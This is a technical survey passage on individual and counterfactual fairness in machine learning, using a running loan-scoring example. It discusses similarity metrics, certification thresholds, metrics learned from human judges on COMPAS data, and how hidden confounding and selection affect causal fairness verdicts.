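Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, measured how much the definition of similarity matters for ordinary models. They used five datasets to train random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. For each forest, they calculated the share of test cases that get the same label as every possible similar case.

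They did this under several definitions of similarity. Under one, two cases are similar if they differ only in chosen categorical attributes. Under another, they may differ only in chosen numerical features, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

| Dataset | Prediction | Attribute that may change | Fair when it changes | Fair under small numerical differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income | Sex | 91.7% | 85.4% |
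| Compas | Reoffending | Race | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Crime | Violent crime in a community | State | 86.2% | 31.8% |
| German | Credit risk | Sex | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Health | Ten-year mortality | Sex and age group | 7.8% | 47.7% |

The Crime forest looks fairly good under the categorical definition and poor under the numerical one, while the Health forest does much better under the numerical one. Ranzato and colleagues prove that a model that is fair under one definition of similarity is also fair under any narrower one, meaning one whose similar pairs all count as similar under the first. This is why the loan scorer's gap could not shrink as the definition widened from the attribute-flip test to equal weights and then to zero weight on the postcode. Neither the categorical nor the numerical definition contains the other, so a model can do well under either one and badly under the other.

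The 7.8 per cent figure for Health uses a definition that requires a mortality forecast to stay the same when a patient's age group changes. That requirement may be sensible for an insurer setting premiums, though people disagree about it, but a hospital deciding whom to screen is unlikely to want it. Ranzato and colleagues trained a decision tree that meets the requirement for 99.99 per cent of test cases. Its accuracy was 77.9 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for the forest.

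### Working backwards from the model

In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) start with a model and look for a metric under which it is individually fair, since people may find it easier to judge a proposed metric than to write one. Such a metric exists for every model, because any model meets the Lipschitz condition exactly if the distance between two people is defined as the difference between its outputs for them.

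That metric is as complicated as the model, so they restrict the search to weighted ℓp distances. For a linear model, they prove that there is a single minimal metric, meaning that no other distance of this kind is at least as strict for every pair and still lets the model pass. It uses p = 1 and takes the absolute values of the model's coefficients as weights. For the loan scorer, it is

d(x, x') = 0.5·|difference in income| + 0.3·|difference in postcode index|.

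The two officials can now argue about a specific equivalence. If 1 on the income scale stands for £100,000, moving from the bottom of the postcode scale to the top counts as much as an extra £60,000 of income. A lender who defends the scorer has to defend treating those two differences as equal.

Neural networks don't have such a readable metric, so Yeom and Fredrikson change the network to fit a chosen one. They add random noise to a person's features many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and use the share of copies in each class as the new output. The smaller a feature's weight in the metric, the more noise it gets and the less it can affect the result. If the shares are exact, the new model is provably fair under the chosen metric, which can be any weighted ℓp metric with positive weights. In practice they estimate the shares from 100,000 copies, which adds a small error and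 a small chance that the guarantee fails.

This method can produce a certificate for many different metrics, so a certificate is no evidence that the metric is right. In the experiments, the weights come from a simple linear model trained on the same data, so a feature may matter roughly as much as it helps that model predict. An official who thinks lenders may use anything that predicts default would find this choice natural, but it would worry one who sees the postcode as a proxy, because a postcode that predicts default well would get a large weight.

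Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, considers a purer version of the predictive view, in which the distance between two applicants depends only on their probabilities of repaying. The distance is zero if the probabilities are the same and one otherwise, so the model must give the same output to people with the same probability. If applicants' features are so detailed that nearly everyone has a slightly different probability, this requirement applies to hardly any pairs and rules out very little. Räz finds the same problem with metrics that put weight on whatever makes each person unique, such as a fingerprint or a full DNA sequence.

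### Thresholds and the people covered

If ε is too small, the verifier never compares some people who are similar in every way that matters, so a model can be certified even if it treats them unequally. If ε is too large, the lender has to give nearly the same score to people who differ in relevant ways, so some reliable borrowers may be denied loans and some unreliable ones may get loans they can't repay. Whoever chooses ε has to weigh these errors, which hurt different people, against each other.

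Data analysts often set ε in units that have no moral meaning. In the Adult data, the 0.3 standard deviations that Ranzato and colleagues use equal 3.95 years of age. In a population whose ages varied half as much, 0.3 standard deviations would equal about two years, although age would be no more relevant to anyone's income. Another of their definitions allows a difference of 2.63 years between people aged up to 37 and 5.26 years between older people. This reflects a view about how much a year matters at different ages, which may well be reasonable.

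If the metric gives postcode zero weight, the loan scorer passes when δ is raised from 0.1 to 0.35. But the lender could then refuse up to 350 more out of every 1,000 applicants in one position than out of 1,000 similar applicants in another. Reducing ε can't restore the original verdict, because even applicants with identical incomes can have scores that differ by 0.30.

δ limits the absolute difference between scores, so it treats 0.20 and 0.28 the same as 0.92 and 1.00. In the first pair, one applicant's chance of a loan is 40 per cent higher than the other's. In the second, one applicant faces an 8 per cent chance of refusal and the other none. A regulator who cares about ratios would need a different specification.

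The input domain can matter even more when the similarity metric gives a feature zero weight, because only the domain limits how far apart two similar people can be on that feature. If the lender restricts its business to postcodes with an index between 0.4 and 0.55, the postcode can add at most 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 to the score gap. The largest gap is then 0.095, so the scorer passes with δ at 0.1. The certificate does not cover people outside those postcodes, who cannot get a loan.

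Biswas and Rajan take the range of each feature from the training data. This is convenient, but a bank that has never lent to people over 75 may have no records of them, and a domain built from its records would leave them out.

Some problems with the domain are plain mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a colour feature coded as two binary variables, one for white and one for black. If the two can vary independently, the verifier will check a person who belongs to neither category, with both variables set to 0, and may reject a model because of that person. They require exactly one variable to be 1, and I doubt anyone would object.

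### Gerrymandering a fair score

Even if everyone agrees on the metric, individual fairness limits how differently a model may treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat dissimilar people differently. Räz proves that someone can exploit this to lower one group's scores more than another's while keeping the model individually fair.

Start with a score M that satisfies |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. Then apply a function φ that never moves two scores further apart. The new score satisfies

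|φ(M(x)) − φ(M(y))| ≤ |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

so it is individually fair under the same metric. For the same reason, φ cannot increase δ_max, and a threshold certificate for the old score also holds for the new one.

Räz calls one such function a local contraction. It moves every score in an interval from t to t' down to t, lowers every score above the interval by t' − t, and leaves lower scores unchanged. Räz proves that this reduces group A's average score by at least as much as group B's if A's density of members is at least as high as B's at every score in the interval and the two groups have equal shares of their members above the interval.

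The members above the interval all lose the same amount, and this costs both groups equally. A member with a score r inside the interval loses r − t. If f_A and f_B are the densities of the two groups' scores, A's extra loss is

∫ (r − t)·(f_A(r) − f_B(r)) dr, taken from t to t',

which is never negative, and is positive if A's density is strictly higher over some part of the interval. A similar result holds for separate scores.

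Räz illustrates the idea with job applicants and the interval from 0.4 to 0.5. Here is a version with numbers for two groups of 100 applicants each.

| Old score | New score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.48 | 0.40 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average before** | | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| **Average after** | | 0.340 | 0.364 |

The two groups' averages start equal and end 0.024 apart. If the employer keeps the cut-off at 0.45, 40 applicants from group A and 10 from group B lose their places. Lowering it to 0.35 would restore all 50.

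Räz also describes a folding map, which reverses the order of scores within the interval. With the same interval, 0.42 becomes 0.38 and 0.48 becomes 0.32, so the weaker candidate ranks above the stronger one. Scores above the interval move down by twice its width. No two scores move further apart, so the result is still individually fair. In the example, the difference between the group averages doubles to 0.048.

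The manipulation works only if one group is over-represented in some interval, and whoever carries it out has to accept some harm to the other group and some loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that any certificate is wrong, because individual fairness doesn't require equal group averages. Räz concludes that anyone who wants equal averages must require them separately. He also suggests requiring models to preserve the order of scores in some settings. That would rule out folding, but a contraction never reverses the order of two candidates, so a check for reversals would miss it. Comparing the group averages would reveal it. Räz adds that the harm can be unintentional, since a developer might apply a contraction simply to normalise the scores.

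## Learning the similarity metric from people

So far the similarity metric has come from whoever wrote the specification. Another option is to ask people who is similar to whom and fit a metric to their answers. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, argue that people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise particular cases of it. If so, asking about cases may reveal views that people couldn't write down as a list of weights.

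### A fair-minded arbiter

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento imagines a human fairness arbiter who is fair-minded, has no explicit biases, answers honestly and knows the field well enough to judge who is similar for the task. The arbiter answers two kinds of question: whether person a is closer to b or to c, and how far apart two people are, as a number from 0 to 1. She doesn't have to describe the metric itself. Few people have practice in giving consistent distances, so Ilvento's method uses the second kind of question as rarely as possible.

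If a learned metric puts two people closer together than they really are, a model has to treat them more alike than necessary. That may cost accuracy, but it never breaks the fairness requirement, so only overestimates are dangerous. Ilvento therefore looks for a metric d̂ that exceeds the arbiter's metric d by no more than a small α:

d̂(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + α for every x and y.

One way to avoid overestimating the distance between two people, x and y, is to pick a representative person r and find everyone's distance from r. By the triangle inequality, |d(r, x) − d(r, y)| is never larger than d(x, y), so it can serve as the estimate.

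In the loan example, suppose the arbiter's metric is the larger of the two feature differences. Take two applicants with the same postcode and incomes of 0.3 and 0.8, and a representative in that postcode with an income of 0.5. The applicants are 0.2 and 0.3 away from the representative, so the estimate is the difference, 0.1, although the applicants are really 0.5 apart. A second representative in the same postcode with an income of 0 is 0.3 and 0.8 away from the applicants and gives the correct answer, 0.5. Neither estimate can be too high, so it is safe to use the larger one. An estimate falls short by at most twice the distance from the representative to the nearer applicant. A random set of representatives therefore works well if most people have close neighbours.

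The arbiter first ranks everyone by distance from r, answering only questions about which of two people is closer. She then gives numerical distances for the first and last person. If these differ by more than α, the method splits the list in half and repeats this step on each half. Otherwise, everyone in that part of the list gets the first person's distance. This rounds distances down by at most α, which explains the α in the guarantee. Sorting 1,000 people takes up to about 10,000 comparisons, but the number of numerical questions grows only with 1/α or the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger.

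Ilvento assumes that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, that the arbiter's opinions stay the same throughout, and that the arbiter's answers are consistent. The procedure is a poor test of consistency because an efficient sorting method never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier ones. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the numerical answers and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to decide.

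### How errors in the metric affect the certificate

Suppose a verifier has proved that |f(x) − f(x')| ≤ δ whenever d̂(x, x') ≤ ε + α. Now take any two people who are similar under the true metric, so that d(x, x') ≤ ε. Then

d̂(x, x') ≤ d(x, x') + α ≤ ε + α,

and the proof covers them. Certifying a model under the learned metric at ε + α therefore guarantees fairness under the true metric at ε.

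The wider threshold makes the certificate harder to obtain. Suppose the learned metric for the loan scorer gives weight 1 to both features, and the lender knows only that its distances exceed the arbiter's by at most 0.05. The verifier must then use a threshold of 0.15 instead of 0.1, and the largest gap rises from 0.08 to 0.12. This is above δ = 0.1, so the scorer loses its certificate, although its formula hasn't changed and it may well be fair under the arbiter's metric. It would keep the certificate only if α were at most 0.025.

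A lender who ignored α and certified at 0.1 would pass, but the certificate would not cover two applicants whom the arbiter puts 0.08 apart and the learned metric puts 0.12 apart. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) shows how much can depend on which side of the threshold such a pair falls. Suppose a model gives two people scores of 0 and 1, and the largest gap allowed between similar people is 0.1. Each score has to move by 0.45 if their distance is just under the threshold, but neither has to move if it is just over. The Lipschitz condition has no threshold, so the same error only adds α to the permitted difference.

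This derivation assumes a true metric, but the two officials who disagree about postcodes have different ones. Two applicants with equal incomes at opposite ends of the postcode scale are 1 apart for the official who gives postcode full weight and 0 apart for the one who gives it none. A learned metric that puts them 0.5 apart has an α of at least 0.5 relative to the second official, and more data on both officials' views would not reduce it.

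### Guarantees for most pairs

Nobody can check the bound on α for every pair of people. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) consider a panel of experts who give distances for a small random sample of pairs. They assume that the experts' answers are noisy but right on average, and assume nothing about the form of the metric. No sample can then guarantee fairness for every pair, because the metric could put any unsampled pair at distance zero.

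A sample can still support a weaker guarantee. Suppose a panel that makes no mistakes checks a learned metric on 500 random pairs and finds no overestimate larger than α. The lender can then be 95 per cent confident that such overestimates affect at most about 0.6 per cent of all pairs.

The certificate is about similar pairs, which are rare. If a share p of all pairs have errors above α and a share q are truly similar, the certificate may miss up to p/q of the similar pairs. For loan applicants spread evenly over both scales, q is about 3.6 per cent at ε = 0.1, so the certificate could miss a sixth of the similar pairs. These could all involve the same group of people. The verifier's proof still covers every pair under the learned metric, but under the true metric the lender has only a statistical guarantee.

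Kim and colleagues propose metric multifairness, which replaces the requirement for each pair with one for sets of pairs. In each set, the average difference in scores may exceed the average distance by at most a small constant τ. They point out that comparing only whole racial groups would give weak protection. If one group had better credit on average, a lender could favour its unqualified members over qualified members of the other group. They therefore use a large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. The number of expert answers they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, but it rises as the smallest set gets rarer.

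If the pairs in one set are 0.01 apart on average and τ is 0.01, their scores differ by at most 0.02 on average, so at most a fifth of the pairs can have scores 0.1 or more apart. People in groups too small or too complicated for the collection to pick out have no such protection.

### Fitting a metric to imperfect answers

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, assume more about the metric so that they can learn it from imperfect data. They use a Mahalanobis distance on an embedding chosen in advance, so they only have to learn the matrix. They also assume that in many fields people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and they want the metric to capture that agreement.

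One of their methods, FACE, starts with groups of people whom the judges consider comparable. It finds the directions in which members of a group differ most and gives those directions zero weight. For example, if the judges group together loan applicants with similar incomes and very different postcodes, FACE gives postcode zero weight. If incomes within the groups also vary a lot, the method may wrongly discount income.

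The theorem for FACE shows why better groups can matter more than bigger ones. It bounds the error in the matrix by the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparable pairs. The other is

b = 1/(ρ − 1),

where ρ compares two kinds of variation among comparable people. It is the smallest variance along the sensitive directions, which the metric should ignore, divided by the largest variance from everything else. More data doesn't reduce b. If ρ is 11, b is 0.1. If ρ is 2, b is 1, and the bound says nothing, because two matrices of this kind can never differ by more than 1.

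The bound holds with high probability over the choice of data if the statistical model is right. When it holds, it applies to every pair of people at once. Multiplying it by the squared distance between two people's embeddings gives an α for that pair. This guarantee is stronger than one from checking random pairs, but it depends on assumptions about how people's features vary.

Mukherjee and colleagues also propose EXPLORE, which uses yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable. It assumes that a judge says yes with probability 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the distance between them under the true metric. This probability is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.24 at distance 2. EXPLORE chooses the matrix that makes the observed answers most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend it when judges are noisy or groups are mixed. But EXPLORE treats disagreement between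 two judges about a pair as chance variation around a single metric, even if the judges have different views of fairness.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a Mahalanobis metric from closer-or-further questions alone. They allow for judges who make mistakes, more often when the two distances are nearly equal, and prove that the learned matrix approaches the true one as the number of people grows. They also train classifiers to be fair under the learned metric, and their fairness measure differs by less than 1 per cent between the learned and true metrics.

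These experiments used simulated judges, and each simulation started from a true metric that the researchers had generated at random. The experiments therefore test whether the algorithm can recover a metric, not whether people have one. The simulations with artificial data used answers to about half of all possible questions about 120 people, roughly 840,000 in total.

### Human judges and the COMPAS data

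Three experiments that collected human judgements used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered the records to examine COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that some American judges consult when deciding on bail.

Shah asked about similarity most directly. Ten annotators judged whether a risk assessment system should treat two defendants similarly, for 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.549 for the African-American pairs and 0.512 for the white pairs. The annotators therefore reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Shah then fitted a metric for each population to the majority vote on each pair, which doesn't show how many annotators disagreed with it.

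In a second study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged how large a difference in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants, in effect choosing δ. Each judged 200 pairs. Shah estimated the gap at which each respondent would accept half the cases, and the median was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents. Shah concludes that the medians alone don't establish a difference between the populations. Each panel also judged defendants of its own race, so any difference could come from the defendants rather than the respondents.

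Respondents within a panel differed more than the two medians did. On a stricter measure requiring 90 per cent acceptance, the middle half of the white respondents had limits ranging from 0.035 to 0.178. Shah had selected the pairs of defendants using the fitted metric, although respondents read in the instructions that an earlier phase had confirmed that the defendants were similar. Errors in the metric could therefore also have affected the choice of δ.

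Jung and colleagues used people's judgments about pairs directly, without learning a metric. They showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants, with each defendant's race listed, and asked whether the two should get the same prediction. They then used the answers as constraints on a classifier. The judges don't have to agree or give answers that fit any metric. In the general version of the method, a judge can also say that one person should be treated at least as well as another. The paper's theorem shows only that the average unfairness on new random pairs will be close to the average on the judged pairs, so it is not a guarantee for every pair.

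Some students' constraints allowed large reductions in unfairness with a slight loss of accuracy, but for others the best available trade-off was hardly better than mixing the most accurate classifier with random guesses. Even among students who had imposed about 16 constraints each, the classifier's error rate varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Each student saw a different random set of pairs, which may explain some of this variation.

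In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) inferred similarity from ratings of individual defendants. They recruited 29 Americans who had served on a jury and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. For each of 200 defendants, each participant rated the likelihood of reoffending on a five-point scale and said whether to grant bail.

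The participants applied very different standards for bail. Among the defendants each had rated as likely to reoffend, one participant granted bail to 95.6 per cent and another to none. The learned metrics used only the risk ratings, so they could not reflect cases where two people agreed about a defendant's risk but disagreed about how to treat him. Participants also earned a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant had reoffended, which gave them a reason to predict future arrests instead of saying what they thought was fair.

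The metrics learned from these ratings predicted ratings of other defendants slightly better than straight-line distance did, and were much better at judging which of two defendants was closer to a third. Wang and colleagues also trained metrics on COMPAS's own risk scores and report that these beat straight-line distance by a large margin, but the difference looks more modest in their numbers. The better of the two learned metrics got 38 per cent of comparisons wrong, against 40 per cent for straight-line distance. When they kept only comparisons with a wide difference in scores, the figures were 30 per cent and 35 per cent.

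None of the three papers reports testing whether participants would answer the same question the same way twice, so they provide no direct evidence for Ilvento's assumption that the arbiter's opinions stay the same. That assumption would be hard to meet in practice. Wang's participants took about 71 minutes to assess 200 defendants. At that pace, one arbiter would need about 59 hours to make 10,000 comparisons for each representative, and she could get tired or change her mind in that time.

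### Biased judges

In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) doubt that experts can say how similar two people are, and ask only which people are equally deserving. They expect the answers to be subjective and noisy. They write that combining many people's answers can help, but that the result may still not be perfectly fair.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, explains that combining answers may not be enough, because it reduces errors that vary randomly between judges but not errors that the judges share. Fleisher cites extensive psychological research on implicit biases, which affect people's judgments without their knowledge. An arbiter could meet Ilvento's condition of having no explicit biases and still have implicit ones. Some philosophers and psychologists think that these biases are explicit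 ones that people hide, but Fleisher replies that hidden biases would distort a metric just as much.

For example, suppose each judge's distances have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, and every judge also puts people from different ethnic groups 0.1 too far apart. Averaging the answers of 100 judges reduces the random error to 0.02 but leaves the bias at 0.1. Overestimating distances is the dangerous kind of error, because the verifier then fails to compare some similar people from different groups. Checking more pairs with the same panel wouldn't reveal the bias, because the panel would repeat it. The bias would also violate Kim and colleagues' assumption that answers are right on average.

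Fleisher doesn't conclude that researchers should stop asking people. Moral philosophers also rely on human intuitions, and a metric that an expert writes by hand can contain the same biases. He suggests using individual fairness together with group criteria, which can detect a bias that shows up only in averages. If the loan scorer passed under a learned metric but gave one ethnic group much lower scores on average, the lender would have reason to examine the metric. Fleisher thinks group criteria are less prone to implicit bias, though not immune. But several of the most promising ones are incompatible with each other, so someone would have to choose among them.

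He also points to reflective equilibrium, a method in which philosophers compare their intuitions about cases with general principles and revise whichever seem less secure. A panel could do something similar with a learned metric. If the panel's answers implied that moving across the whole postcode scale mattered as much as £60,000 of income, its members could decide whether they believed that and change their answers if not. This works only if they can interpret the metric, so it suits a short list of weights better than a learned embedding.

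Another possible safeguard is to hide the protected attribute from the judges. Shah left race off the defendants' profiles, although the task's heading named the population. Jung and colleagues included race, and noted that a student who thought the police targeted minorities could then give less weight to minority defendants' criminal records. Hiding race may prevent some prejudiced answers, but it also prevents this adjustment, which some people would consider a correction for bias and others a bias.

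## Fairness defined by a causal model

Causal definitions of fairness compare an applicant with herself as she would have been if her protected attribute had been different. If that difference would also have changed her postcode, the comparison includes the new postcode. A similarity metric instead compares different people, whether an expert writes it or a panel supplies the judgments behind it.

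### Computing a counterfactual

The comparison needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations specifying which variables cause which. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, define it by four parts: background variables, whose causes lie outside the model; observed variables; an equation for each observed variable, which computes it from its causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Changing a variable on the right-hand side of an equation changes the variable on the left, but not the reverse.

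Suppose that in the loan example the protected attribute a is 0 or 1, and that

postcode index = 0.4 + 0.4a + u,

where u is a background variable between 0 and 0.2 that stands for everything else that affects where a person lives. Income does not depend on a. Call this the direct-effect model. People with a = 0 have postcode indices from 0.4 to 0.6, and people with a = 1 have indices from 0.8 to 1.

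An applicant has a = 1, an income of 0.5, a postcode index of 0.9 and a score of 0.72. Computing her score under a = 0 takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background variables. Since 0.9 = 0.4 + 0.4 + u, her u is 0.1.
2. Change the attribute. Set a to 0, and leave u and her income alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on a. Her postcode index becomes 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, and her score becomes 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.60.

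Her score falls by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Every applicant's score changes by the same amount because u cancels out. In many models, several values of the background variables are consistent with the records, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them.

### The causal model as part of the specification

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a definition. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

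P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a' of the attribute. U stands for the background variables, and A←a' means setting the attribute to a' and recomputing. Both sides start from the same actual person.

The definition allows no change in the score. Even if we allow a change of up to δ = 0.1, to match the earlier certificates, the loan scorer fails because its score changes by 0.12. It passed under the metric with equal weights because that metric never compares applicants whose postcode indices differ by 0.4.

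The specification no longer needs ε or feature weights, but it includes the causal model. If the coefficient of a in the postcode equation were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the score would move by 0.09 and the scorer would pass. Kusner and colleagues assume that someone supplies the model, and they distinguish three levels of commitment. At the weakest, a predictor uses only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. Its designer needs to know only which features come after the attribute in the causal order, but few features can be used. At the next level, the designer postulates hidden factors, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features. At the strongest, the designer writes down complete equations with error terms, as in the direct-effect model.

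Any predictor that uses only inputs unaffected by the attribute is counterfactually fair. The postcode index doesn't qualify in the loan example, but u does, and the lender can recover it by subtracting the effect of a:

g = 0.2 + 0.5·income + 0.3·(postcode index − 0.4a).

Changing a shifts the postcode index and the correction by the same 0.4, so g stays the same. But the lender needs a to compute g. Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges members of that race, but a linear model that uses both colour and race can correct for the difference. Deleting the protected column can therefore make a model less fair by this definition.

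Kusner and colleagues tried the method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. An ordinary predictor that used every feature had a typical error of 0.873. The counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 with complete equations and 0.929 with a hidden knowledge variable. They also checked the ordinary predictors for unfairness by generating counterfactual students from the knowledge model. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions, while changing sex hardly did. They assumed for this check that the knowledge model is true, so the results can't show whether race really affects grades in the way the model describes.

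### Two models that fit the same data

Now suppose that a does not affect where people live. A hidden variable h, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, determines both:

a = h, and postcode index = 0.4 + 0.4h + u.

We call this the common-cause model. For the applicant with a postcode index of 0.9, abduction gives h = 1 and u = 0.1. Setting a to 0 replaces the equation a = h but does not change h, so her postcode index is still 0.9 and her score is still 0.72.

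To compare the two models, let a be 0 or 1 with equal probability and u be spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 in both.

| | Direct-effect model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Postcode index when a = 0 | Evenly spread, 0.4 to 0.6 | Evenly spread, 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Postcode index when a = 1 | Evenly spread, 0.8 to 1 | Evenly spread, 0.8 to 1 |
| Change in score when a changes | 0.12 | 0 |
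| Verdict at δ = 0.1 | Fail | Pass |

In the common-cause model, h always equals a, so replacing h with a in the postcode equation changes no recorded value. Every combination of attribute, income and postcode therefore has the same probability under both models, and a lender cannot learn from such records which model is right, however many it collects.

An experiment that assigned a at random would distinguish the models, because postcodes would depend on a only in the direct-effect model, but nobody can assign race at random. Even experimental data would leave some disputes open, since Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same experimental results. For example, the direct-effect equation could stay the same for people with a = 0, while the postcode index becomes 1 − u for people with a = 1. The postcodes in each group would have the same distribution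 as before, with or without an experiment, but changing a would now move the score by between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on u. At δ = 0.15, the scorer passes under the original equation and fails under this one.

Kusner and colleagues respond to the common-cause model by arguing that anything that causes a protected attribute should also be protected. For example, someone who protects race should also protect the mother's race. If h is protected, changing it moves the score by 0.12 and the scorer fails under both models. Their argument is convincing when h is the mother's race. It is less so when a is religion and h is the town where an applicant grew up, because people may disagree about whether a lender must ignore the applicant's home town.

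Studies of the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida show the same problem outside toy examples. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) built a causal graph from their own assumptions and an algorithm that infers causal structure from data. They allowed hidden common causes wherever the data did. In the resulting graph, race affects neither the COMPAS score nor anything that leads to it, and only hidden causes link the two. The counterfactual effect of race is therefore zero by construction, and they conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. Rho and colleagues attribute between 23 and 28 points to the hidden causes and argue that this should still count as unfair.

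Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, placed race, age and sex first in the causal order and assumed no hidden causes. They trained three classifiers on records from the same source, without race as an input. When they changed white defendants' race to African-American, 27 to 42 per cent of the predictions that a defendant would not reoffend flipped. The two papers audited different models, so the causal assumptions don't explain the whole contrast. But in an audit that puts race first and rules out hidden causes, any link between race and criminal record has to count as an effect of race.

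Valério and colleagues repeated the causal inference on 100 resampled versions of the data and report narrow ranges for their results, such as 25 to 29 per cent for one classifier. These ranges cover uncertainty among causal graphs that satisfy the assumptions, but not uncertainty about the assumptions themselves. Changing the assumptions had a large effect in their experiment with artificial data. On the same data, 58 per cent of one classifier's negative predictions flipped when they put the protected attribute first in the order, but only 0.4 per cent flipped when they dropped the ordering and instead forbade a direct effect of the attribute on one of the two features.

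### How much hidden causes matter

Since data can't rule out hidden causes, another approach is to ask how strong they would have to be to invalidate the guarantee. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for the law school data. In statistics, confounding means that a common cause links two variables.

In their starting model, race affects both earlier grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores. They fitted the equations assuming that the two error terms were independent, and trained a predictor on those error terms. If the model is right, that predictor is counterfactually fair. They then supposed that a hidden cause gave the error terms a correlation of p, refitted the equations, and used the new equations to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores. The predictor now gave different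 results for the real and the counterfactual student. The average squared difference between these results measures the unfairness the original model missed.

This unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose only slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose faster again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit of the model caused the initial jump and numerical instability the final rise. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. They found a similar curve using a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work and searched for the combination of correlations, within a set limit, that produced the most unfairness.

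On both datasets, the unfairness stayed below the figures for two ordinary predictors, one using every feature and the other using every feature except race. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because the figures measure different things. For the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from those of the counterfactually fair predictor, not how much they would change if a person's race changed.

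The hidden causes in this study also link the features to each other but not to race. If all the equations were linear, such causes would make no difference, because the counterfactuals would depend only on the total effect of race on each score, which the data would still reveal. In the common-cause model, h links the attribute to the postcode, and the verdict changes even though every equation is linear.

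In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow hidden causes of this second kind. They study a related family of criteria that separate the direct effect of an attribute, its indirect effect through other features, and the association that comes from common causes. For each of these three, they compute the largest and smallest values compatible with the data and with a limit Γ on the strength of the hidden causes. They also train neural networks to keep the worst case small, and try this on predictions of prison sentences.

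At Γ = 1 there is no confounding. Larger values let the hidden circumstances of people with a given attribute differ more from those of the population as a whole. If half the population has the attribute and Γ is 3, a hidden circumstance can be between half as common and one and a half times as common among them as in the whole population. In the common-cause model, h = 0 never occurs among people with a = 1, although half the population has it. No finite Γ allows that, so this kind of analysis would exclude the common-cause model however large a limit the analyst chose. It could include weaker versions, in which h only makes a more likely. Someone also has to choose Γ before the calculation starts, and Schröder and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field or rules of thumb based on the data.

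### People missing from the data

Selection, like hidden causes, can undermine these models. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that almost all the models in this literature assume that the background variables are independent and that the protected attribute shares no causes with any other variable. These assumptions imply that people with a = 0 would, on average, have looked exactly like the people with a = 1 if their attribute had been 1. A randomised trial guarantees this by assigning treatments by lot, but there is no such guarantee for loan applicants or law students, because they select themselves.

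Suppose the direct-effect model is true of the whole population, but the lender's records include only people with postcode indices between 0.5 and 0.9. In poorer areas nobody applies, and in richer ones nobody needs to borrow. Applicants with a = 0 then have indices from 0.5 to 0.6, and those with a = 1 from 0.8 to 0.9. The equation

postcode index = 0.5 + 0.3a + u', with u' between 0 and 0.1,

fits these records perfectly. Under it, changing a moves the score by 0.09 and the scorer passes. The true change is 0.12. Some applicants would not have applied at all if their attribute had been different.

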